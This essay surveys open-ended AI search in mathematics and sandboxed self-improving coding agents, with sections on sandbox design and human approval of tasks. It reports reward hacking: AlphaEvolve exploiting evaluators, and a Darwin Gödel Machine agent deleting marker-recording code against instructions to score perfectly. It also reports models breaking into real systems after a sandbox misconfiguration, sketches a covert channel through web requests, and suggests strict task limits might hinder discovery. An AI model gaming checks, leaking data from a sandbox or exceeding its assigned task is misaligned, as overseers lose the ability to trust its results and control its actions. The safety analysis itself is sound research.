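FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searched this domain by evolving short programs. A language model wrote variants of a program, an evaluator ran and scored them, and the model wrote new variants based on the better ones. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. The largest cap set previously known in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FunSearch's results as some of the first that a system driven by a language model achieved on open problems.

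AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needs thousands of samples from a language model instead of millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao was one of the four mathematicians involved.

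For most problems, each program searched for an answer instead of producing one directly. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems (34%), matched it for 36 (54%) and fell short on 8 (12%). Mathematicians had already solved some of the problems, so a match was the best possible outcome on those.

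One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found sets with at most

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. If *p* is 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms but a larger possible error. A second AI system wrote a proof, and a third turned it into a form that a computer could check.

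AlphaEvolve's discoveries were new, but most were not very surprising. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, and probably isn't the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

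In two experiments, the researchers wanted AlphaEvolve to find programs that would work for problems of every size. They got better results when they gave it earlier solutions only for small sizes. With less data, it seemed more likely to find a general idea. Limiting the information given to a search may therefore improve its results.

The other experiment concerned Nikodym sets, relatives of Kakeya sets, in a plane with *q*<sup>2</sup> points, where *q* is the square of a prime. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly *q* log *q* points. After being told only that a set could leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, it eventually found several that did. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the first sets leave out about 94,000 points and the later ones about a million. The rules allowed the better sets from the start, so no restriction caused AlphaEvolve's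 initial failure to find them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

An evaluator can measure the size of a construction, but many mathematical claims need a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. A search can submit any number of wrong proofs without harm, because the kernel should reject them all. In 2026, AI systems produced several results that experts had good reason not to expect, and Lean confirmed them.

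One surprising discovery concerns two textbook problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* numbers. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for *n* points. Decades of work had barely improved on these methods. Researchers had hypothesized that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used these hypotheses as evidence that many other problems are hard too.

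*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm discovered by an internal Anthropic model, a version of Claude. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save only about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous constant factors make it potentially impractical. The result matters for theory because experts had believed that no such saving existed.

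Both results come from a new way to multiply two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product are needed. Older methods split the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones and carry out all of them. The new algorithm skips every branch that contributes only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches themselves without success. The version that worked relies on an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, in which many entries share the same branches.

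Researchers had already found ways to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem that this kind of multiplication solves. They devised these conversions, called reductions, to show that this problem must be hard. When it turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions became part of fast algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. The reductions were stepping stones in the strict sense, because nobody had devised them to make anything faster.

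The second result concerns the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Both start from a square table of numbers and multiply together one number from each row and column, in every possible way. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for the table with rows 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9.

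A 20 by 20 table gives about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products. The determinant has shortcuts that avoid calculating them all. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. This conjecture, called VP ≠ VNP, resembles P ≠ NP, but proving it wouldn't settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can also manipulate numbers in other ways.

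On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that VP ≠ VNP. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, describes a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI released a proof by a different route less than four hours later, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Valiant had predicted this result, but more than forty years of work had given little reason to expect a proof soon. Nobody had shown that computing the permanent of a table with *m* rows takes more than about *m*<sup>2</sup> log *m* operations. The new proofs show that the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of *m*.

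The third result is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes below any given size stays close to a known estimate. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

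The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) says this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it unreadable.

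This affects whether such a search is open-ended for people, because Hughes and colleagues' definition requires the observer to learn from the artifacts. Go players could improve by studying AlphaGo's moves. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years. Until then, the proof will help people understand later proofs much less than a readable one would.

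### Searches that exploit flaws in the checking

Automatic checking makes formal domains attractive, but a search that tries millions of candidates is good at finding mistakes in the checker. Georgiev and colleagues observed this repeatedly and called it a "cheating phenomenon". AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited evaluators that tested a condition only at selected points, and sometimes exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

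Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at each of these points, but it equals −1 at 0.05, halfway between two of them. If such functions score higher, the search will move towards them, even though none of them solves the problem.

Lean leaves much less room for this, but its kernel is also a program and can contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in the kernel and other proof checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. He wrote a new checker with a proof of its own correctness, and people can also compare the verdicts of dozens of independent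 checkers.

A correct checker can still approve a proof of the wrong statement. Someone might mean to state a theorem about every even number above 2 but accidentally add the condition that the number is below 2. No number satisfies both conditions, so the theorem is trivially true and proves nothing about even numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they ruled out this kind of error. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

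Errors of this kind would be especially damaging in a search that builds on its own results. Ordinary logic allows any statement to be proved from a single contradiction, so one false theorem in the archive could make everything derived from it worthless, although it would harm nobody outside the system.

### Who chose the questions

Formal domains clearly leave room for surprise, but that doesn't yet make these searches open-ended. People chose most of the questions, and many of the results came from very capable directed search. This table compares what people asked for with what they got:

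| Search | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Win at Go | Winning moves that experts thought unlikely |
| AlphaEvolve on permutations | Examples with a high score | A structure nobody had noticed |
| Claude on cryptography | Check and improve cryptographic constructions | Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths |
| Claude, August 2026 | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | A different theorem about the same function |
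| Alpöge and Claude, November 2026 | Prove the Riemann hypothesis | A proof |

The Riemann proof involved the most human direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The August theorem also began with a person. Claude (2026) states in the paper on it that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, although Anthropic describes the theorem as an unintended by-product of the original request.

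The permutation result shows that a search with a fixed score can still find something the score did not specify. Five mathematicians were studying networks that connect different ways of ordering a deck of cards, and they used AlphaEvolve to look for parts of these networks with a large d-invariant, which measures how complicated a part is. AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines. The mathematicians noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two, and worked out why. The parts it had found were hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube.

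Jordan Ellenberg, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine, "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes." The score measured only the d-invariant, so a system that kept the score and discarded the program would have lost the hypercube discovery. People supplied the open-ended part of the search by taking an interest in something they hadn't asked for.

The 3SUM algorithm needed less human help. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to investigate open problems in cryptography, including constructions that are secure only if a certain network problem is hard. The model found a faster algorithm for that problem instead of improving the constructions. The session produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) without any human input. Every step stayed within mathematics, but a rule that held the model strictly to its assigned task might have prevented the discovery. Such a rule could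 have hindered this search more than the limits of the domain did.

Lehman and Stanley argued that a search aimed at an ambitious goal tends to throw away its stepping stones. The search that produced the Riemann proof reached such a goal, but it didn't have to find all its stepping stones itself. Torres cites a number theorist who saw the proof as drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Many mathematicians built that theory while pursuing other questions, just as others had written the reductions behind the 3SUM result. Directed search can apparently reach very distant goals when it starts from an archive that people have filled with less directed work. These successes are therefore only weak evidence that it could have built such an archive alone.

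### Systems that pose their own conjectures

A better test of open-endedness is a program that chooses its own questions. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, started with basic set concepts and rules of thumb for judging what was interesting. It arrived at numbers, then primes, and then Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. Nearly everything it found was already known. Lenat reported that it became less productive as it moved away from the ideas he had written its rules for. Its successor, EURISKO, could rewrite its own rules of thumb.

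Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, had more success with new conjectures. Georgiev and colleagues mention it as a forerunner of today's systems. It proposed inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. It kept a conjecture only if the inequality held for every graph in the program's collection and gave a tighter bound than all earlier conjectures for at least one of them. The first condition works like a minimal criterion and the second like a test of novelty. When someone found a counterexample, they could add that graph to the collection, which made the criterion stricter.

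One of its conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points in which no two are directly joined. In a row of four points, each joined to the next, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.7, and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel described in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as π and *e*. It calculates a huge number of candidate formulas to a few digits, looks for matches, and then checks these to many more digits. One of its discoveries was

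$$\frac{e}{e-2}=4-\cfrac{1}{5-\cfrac{2}{6-\cfrac{3}{7-\cdots}}}$$

Both sides are about 3.7844. Nobody had asked for this formula, and mathematicians soon proved several of the machine's formulas for *e*.

These programs can surprise people with questions as well as answers, which makes them more open-ended than a search for a proof of one given statement. But their designers had fixed the form of the questions. Graffiti could propose another inequality between graph properties, but it could not rate another branch of mathematics as more interesting. Their results show that a program can produce something new even when the form of its questions is narrow. AM's decline suggests that a search with a fixed standard for what is interesting can run out of discoveries even when its rules allow many more.

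### Results that matter outside the domain

Keeping a search inside mathematics prevents its failed attempts from doing harm, but people can still use its results elsewhere. The faster 3SUM algorithm came from work on cryptographic constructions and undermined the assumption behind them. The speedup is too small to break anything in practice. A much faster attack on a widely used cryptosystem would be dangerous as soon as someone published it. The same concern applies to searches for weaknesses in lattice-based cryptography, which is expected to resist quantum computers. The formal rules would not exclude such an attack, because it would be valid mathematics.

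## Sandboxes, and whether open-ended search needs the world and human culture

Most open-ended searches can't work only within mathematics, because they write programs, control robots or design things for use in the world. Designers can still confine such a search to a sandbox. How much the search loses depends on what information can enter the sandbox, such as test results, web pages and measurements, and what actions can leave it, such as messages, purchases and commands to machines.

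Blocking actions prevents most direct harm, while blocking information is more likely to leave the search with nothing new to learn. The two are hard to separate, because getting information often requires acting. For example, a chemist has to mix two substances to find out whether they react.

### How researchers confine programs that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that improves its own programming ability. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. In each round, an agent from the archive reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The language model never changes. Hyperagents extends this system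 by also letting agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements.

Both teams ran the agents' code under time limits in containers, which give a program its own files and isolate it from the rest of the computer. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had limited network access. Both teams logged every change to the code, so they could trace a fault to the version that introduced it. People monitored the experiments, but nobody had to approve a change to the Darwin Gödel Machine before the system tested and stored it.

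Zhang and colleagues warn on the page where they share their code that model-written programs may behave destructively, although they consider openly malicious actions highly unlikely with the models they used. Sandboxes can also fail through human error. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models broke into real systems during tests after a misconfiguration gave them internet access.

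Both systems improved a great deal inside their sandboxes:

| System | Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Repairs to real software (SWE-bench) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Exercises in several programming languages (Polyglot) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Exercises in several programming languages (Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Rewards for training a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

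Some of this progress came through stepping stones. In the ancestry of the best agent for software repairs, two versions scored worse than their parents but had descendants that beat every earlier agent. In the robot test, agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Agents in Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, while agents from a rival system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

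The gains show that discovery is possible in a sandbox, but not how much the sandbox limited it, because neither team ran the same search with an open network. The effect was probably small for programming tests, where running the code is enough to check an answer. An open network might also have let agents look up published solutions, which would have made the scores meaningless.

A sandbox doesn't protect the search from its own scoring errors. Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in which the language model claimed to have run a tool and invented the result. Their software recorded a marker whenever a tool really ran, and detected the fault by looking for copies of these markers in the model's text. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The best agent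 that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The cheating did no damage outside the container, but a search that relied on this score would have kept building new agents from the one that cheated.

### Closed worlds that stopped producing new things

Artificial life provides the oldest evidence that closed systems stop producing novelty. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray created around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote them for a simulated computer, so they couldn't run directly on real machines. Starting from a program of 80 instructions, evolution produced parasites of 45 instructions that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves, and then hosts that resisted the parasites. Nobody had designed either, but major innovations eventually stopped. Ray later ran Tierra across a network of computers to give the programs a richer environment, but this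 did not produce the explosion of complexity he hoped for.

In 1998, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard compared artificial worlds with the fossil record by measuring how many new components appeared and persisted. This measure kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds. But Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that Geb, a simulated world of creatures with neural networks, passed the same test. A closed world therefore doesn't have to stagnate by this measure, although most did.

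Google DeepMind's AdA is a larger example, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month. The tasks in its simulated world, XLand2, are less varied than their number suggests. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 25 billion tasks come from combining 50,000 layouts of terrain and objects with 500,000 games. One game that people could solve but AdA failed required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand2, so AdA had little chance to learn the skill, however many tasks it practised.

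Bauer and colleagues also trained agents on only 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 layouts and 50,000 games. Agents that trained on the larger set did better on unfamiliar tasks, and the difference was greater for larger neural networks. In another comparison, they kept the number of tasks the same but made them simpler, which could limit how much a larger network helped. Human demonstrations improved AdA's performance on some tasks but couldn't make up for what its training tasks lacked.

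Hughes and colleagues conclude that AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended with ten times as much computation. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can solve every terrain the system can describe. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason.

These cases are good evidence that a search stops finding new things when its supply of problems is fixed, but they are weaker evidence against sandboxes, because designers could build a richer world inside a sandbox. AdA's neural network was also too small to keep learning new skills, and opening the sandbox would not have changed that.

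### What simulations leave out

A richer simulation still differs from the real world, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulation and ran them on the real robot. The controllers transferred well when the random noise in the simulation was close to the noise in the robot's real sensors and motors, and worse when the simulation had much more or much less.

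Searching makes the gap worse, because a search keeps whatever scores well, including designs that score well by mistake. Suppose 1 design in 10,000 is excellent, and the simulator gives top scores to all of these but also to 1 in 1,000 bad designs. About ten of every eleven top-scoring designs are then bad. A search that breeds from the top scorers will produce designs that increasingly fit the simulator's errors.

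The gap can also make a search miss good designs. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip that could tell two musical tones apart. Some of the chip's cells had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. In a simulator that modelled only the wiring, those cells would have had no effect. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio, picking up and amplifying a signal from nearby computers that nobody had thought of as part of the experiment.

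A search in an ordinary simulator could not have found either circuit. Both were also fragile, since Thompson's depended on the physical details of one chip and the radio depended on the equipment in the room. Designers can make simulated results more reliable by randomly varying friction, weight and delays, so that only designs that tolerate the variation do well. But this also removes designs that exploit a real physical effect the simulator doesn't include.

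In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI needs to learn mainly from its own actions and their consequences. They think human data will soon yield little further progress, partly because it includes human mistakes. A system that learned only from people living 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by the actions of spirits. It could reason about those beliefs forever without finding the error, which an experiment might reveal.

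Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that an open-ended system must eventually create and refute its own explanations by interacting with a "source of evidence". That source doesn't have to be the physical world. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more, which a computer checked. A sandbox can contain the source of evidence for mathematics, but not for medicine.

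### How a closed system could keep improving

One theoretical objection to closed systems is that they can't create information. If a deterministic program receives nothing from outside, its state after *t* steps has a short description, consisting of the program, its starting data and the number *t*:

$$K(x_t)\ \lesssim\ K(\text{program and starting data})+\log_2 t$$

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description. If the program and its data take up a million bits, describing the state after a trillion steps takes only about 40 more. But a result with a short description may not be obvious, and someone who can't carry out a trillion steps in their head can learn a great deal from it. Go has short rules, for example, but professionals still learned from the programs that played it.

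Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, makes the strongest case for closed systems. He imagines an agent in a system that nothing enters or leaves, watched by an observer who can measure its performance but can't influence it. He argues that the agent can master any desired ability if three conditions hold:

1. The feedback inside the system is informative and stays in line with what the observer wants.
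2. The agent's experience covers a broad enough range.
3. The agent has enough memory and computing power.

Schaul calls the process Socratic learning when the agent learns from language it produces. He compares it to a circle of philosophers who debate undisturbed for thousands of years. They make no observations, but they can still criticize one another, work out the consequences of what they know and invent new ideas.

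Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. The observer's judgement can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from a substitute, such as a scoring program. Learning can't correct the substitute, so if the scoring program has a flaw like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent may exploit it forever. Schaul wrote in 2024 that no existing way of training language models provided good enough feedback. Human ratings match what people want but have to come from outside the system, and a model that imitates those ratings can be exploited.

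Schaul proposes giving the agent many language games, such as a debate, a negotiation or a contest to write working code, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything at once, and a separate judge could drop games that turn out to be harmful. But when the agent also invents and chooses the games, there is no clear way to score those choices, and Schaul leaves this problem open. He adds that people building a superhuman system should keep checking it and would probably intervene during training, which would let outside input into the sandbox.

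Schaul illustrates how such a system could work with a closed search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The agent has a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures, and earns a point for each new proof. It may also invent and store intermediate results for later use. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found in 2026 didn't come from a closed search, because Alpöge guided the search, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

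In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation...* (2017), Alyssa Adams and colleagues offer a different reason to think a closed system can keep producing novelty. They studied cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a rule determines its next state from its neighbours. A row of four cells has only 16 patterns, so under a fixed rule it must start repeating within 16 steps.

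Adams and colleagues divided their simulated world into an "organism" and an environment. They let the organism's rule change at random, depending on the environment, or depending on both the organism and the environment. In all three cases, the organism could go longer without repeating itself than an isolated system would, and could produce sequences that no fixed rule gives. This happened most often when the rule depended on both, and only that method kept working well as the systems grew.

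The organism needed an environment, but the environment was part of the same simulation. Suppose a four-cell organism has an eight-cell environment and can follow any of 256 rules. The combination of organism, environment and rule has about a million possible states, so it must eventually repeat, but that could take up to a million steps, compared with at most 16 for the organism alone under a fixed rule. The experiment suggests that designers can delay stagnation by letting a search change its own rules. This conflicts with safety limits such as the fixed scoring rules in Hyperagents. The experiment also measured only whether patterns repeated, so the new patterns may not have interested anyone.

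### A nearly closed search for better agents

Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, tested something close to Schaul's closed system. Their agents rewrote their own code in containers with no network access, and received no test tasks or scores. Each agent read the records of two earlier rewriting sessions, including the mistakes, and decided what to improve. Two lines of agents developed side by side for ten generations. Only then did the researchers test the final agents:

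| Test | Language models | Starting agent | Final agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs in Python | GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 77.5% and 75.0% |
| Software repairs in Python | DeepSeek V4 | 81.7% | 86.7% and 86.7% |
| Software repairs in other languages | GPT-5.6 | 53.3% | 60.0% and 58.3% |
| Software repairs in other languages | DeepSeek V4 | 68.3% | 66.7% and 73.3% |
| Command-line tasks | GPT-5.6 | 43.8% | 55.1% and 44.9% |
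| Command-line tasks | DeepSeek V4 | 65.2% | 73.0% and 71.9% |

On average, the final agents did better than the starting agent in all six comparisons, although one agent got worse at repairs in other languages. The absolute gains are modest. On the command-line test, the rise from 65.2% to 73.0% means seven more solved tasks out of 89. Yang and colleagues ran one full search with each family of models, and they say further work should check how consistently the gains appear.

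The agents improved because rewriting code exposed weaknesses that also mattered in other tasks. When the system cut off a long record, an agent wrote a text-search tool. The final agents used such tools to find relevant code in the test tasks. When agents had no access to earlier records, average success on Python repairs fell by 2.1 points with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 points with DeepSeek V4.

The method worked because the agents practised the same skill inside the sandbox that the tests measured outside it. Agents that had to diagnose diseases would learn little about patients by rewriting their own code. The search also wasn't completely closed, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions after reading transcripts from trial runs. Ten generations are too few to show whether the improvement would have levelled off.

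### Whether self-generated data runs out

A closed system has to learn from data it produces itself, which can go wrong if errors build up. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output, the models gradually forget rare cases and then degrade. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original data prevents this. In a simple statistical model, replacing all the data in each round makes the added error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round adds new data and keeps the old, the error after *n* rounds is at most the original error times

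$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\ <\ \frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

After 100 rounds, replacement therefore multiplies the error by 100, while accumulation multiplies it by less than 1.64. An open-ended search that keeps an archive is partly protected in the same way, because it can always return to older artifacts. But preventing collapse isn't enough to produce new knowledge.

Experiments in 2025 tested whether language models could improve by training on questions they wrote themselves. In R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, one copy of a model writes math questions at the limit of another copy's ability. Nobody supplies correct answers, so the system trains on the answer that the second copy gives most often. The models improved, but as the questions became harder, the share of training answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

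Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues also rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first it improved about as much as it did when rewarded for correct answers. With longer training, its performance collapsed because it learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not that answer was right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer is the most common one, so each round of training makes it more likely.

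These failures come from unreliable feedback, not a shortage of questions. The system in "Absolute Zero" avoids the problem by running programs to find the correct output, but that works only for questions a computer can settle.

### Human culture inside the sandbox

The language models in these recent systems were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so a great deal of human culture was already inside the sandbox. Hughes and colleagues argue that this makes open-ended search practical in broad domains, since people make discoveries by building on what others know. Language models can suggest sensible changes to a program, and some systems also use them to judge which tasks are interesting. Earlier systems often needed a person to judge what was interesting. In Picbreeder, for example, visitors to a website chose which images to breed from.

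Some of the discoveries suggest that the searches relied heavily on this stored knowledge. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and SelfSearch invented tools for viewing part of a file and for replacing an exact piece of text. Yang and colleagues note that these resemble tools already known to help coding agents. When Zhang and colleagues let agents in Hyperagents change how the system chooses parents, every run produced versions of a standard formula for balancing promising options against untried ones. The agents' methods scored 0.491 on average, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' method, but the differences were not statistically significant.

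The models may have remembered these solutions or worked them out because they suit the problem, and the experiments can't show which. Either way, the agents mostly rediscovered things people already knew, which is useful but falls short of what defenders of open-ended search hope for.

Stored culture also goes out of date, because a model knows nothing about events or discoveries after its training. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model with fixed training data can't be open-ended for an observer who has learned everything in that data. A single person may take a long time to reach this limit. In their example, someone who reads increasingly difficult articles from one saved copy of Wikipedia could keep finding new and understandable material until their memory was full.

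Designers can replace the language model between runs to update the culture in a sandbox without giving the search outside access. Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its score on software repairs rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The starting agent scored 19.0% with the newer model, so the improvements made in the sandbox still helped.

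### Letting data in but no actions out

Replacing the model is a simple version of a one-way design, in which data enters the sandbox but the search can't act on anything outside. A steadier supply of data may help a search continue. In SPICE, which Bo Liu and colleagues at Meta described in 2025, a model writes questions based on documents from a large collection, then tries to answer them without seeing the documents. The documents provide both new subjects and reliable answers. SPICE improved the models more than similar methods that relied only on the models' own knowledge.

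A one-way design keeps many kinds of discovery possible. A search can prove theorems, write and test software, and find unnoticed patterns in published measurements. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, yet they have learned a great deal by observing them.

But a one-way design excludes discoveries that need a new experiment. Suppose a search receives records of 1,000 plants. Half were fertilized and grown in the sun, and 80% of these flowered. The other half had neither fertilizer nor sun, and 20% flowered. The records can't show whether the fertilizer or the sun caused the difference, and a million more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Anyone who could put 20 fertilized plants in the shade would soon have a good idea of the answer. The search can still find the answer if somebody else has done the experiment and the results are in the data.

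The same limit applies to anything that depends on how the world responds to a new artifact. A sandboxed search can propose a drug or design a game, but it can't test whether the drug works in patients or whether people enjoy the game. It would also miss physical effects that nobody has recorded, like the one that turned Bird and Layzell's circuit into a radio. The search can still produce promising candidates, but people must test them and send the data back in before it can build on the results.

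A search learns more slowly when it can't choose its data, even if the answers it needs exist. Suppose it must identify a number between 1 and 1,024, and each piece of data reveals whether the number is above some cutoff. If the search can choose the cutoffs, it can halve the possibilities each time and needs only 10 answers. If the cutoffs arrive at random, it usually has to wait for the nearest possible cutoff on each side of the number, which takes about 1,500 answers on average.

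However, requesting a web page is also an action, because the program's choice of page carries information out of the sandbox. Choosing one page out of 1,024 can convey 10 bits, so 1,000 requests could carry 10,000 bits, enough for a message of 1,250 characters. A badly designed website might also delete a record or place an order when it receives a request. Designers can avoid both problems by copying a large library into the sandbox beforehand, so that the search can look things up without sending requests outside. The search then loses access only to what the library leaves out.

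Experiments are harder to store in advance. Designers could let the search choose from a fixed list of harmless experiments and have a separate machine run them. A search that could order the shade test would find out whether the fertilizer works. But people would have to write the list, so the search could run only the kinds of experiment those people had already thought of.

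## Human approval of new tasks

Designers can let a search propose any experiment and have people approve each proposal before it runs. Reviewers can then allow harmless ideas that nobody would have put on a fixed list of experiments. But the search can run only the experiments they approve, and no faster than they can review them.

### Four ways to arrange approval

Under the strictest arrangement, people approve every task before the search may use it. Reviewers have less work if they approve only tasks in certain risk classes, such as those that need a network connection, and let the others start at once. They can also read a random sample, mainly to learn how often the system proposes something dangerous. Alternatively, every task can start immediately, and people can veto it later.

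Suppose a system proposes 1,000 tasks a day, 10 of them dangerous. A review takes 6 minutes and a reviewer can spend 6 hours a day on reviews, which makes 60 reviews each. The risk classes cover 200 tasks, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and the sample contains 100. If reviewers never made mistakes, the designs would compare like this:

| Design | Reviews per day | Reviewers needed | Dangerous tasks that start unreviewed |
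|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every task | 1,000 | 17 | 0 |
| Approve by risk class | 200 | 4 | 1 |
| Approve a random sample | 100 | 2 | 9 on average |
| Veto afterwards | up to 1,000 | up to 17 | 10 |

Reviewing only a sample of new tasks gives weak protection against rare dangers. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen tasks and find them all harmless, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all tasks are dangerous. In a system that generates 1,000 tasks a day, that could still mean nearly 30 dangerous tasks a day.

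A veto doesn't slow the search, but it works only if someone can undo the harm the task has already done. In an open-ended search, the task may also have produced other tasks before the veto. If a task and all its descendants each produce one new task a day, a task vetoed after five days already has 31 descendants, and someone has to decide which of them to keep.

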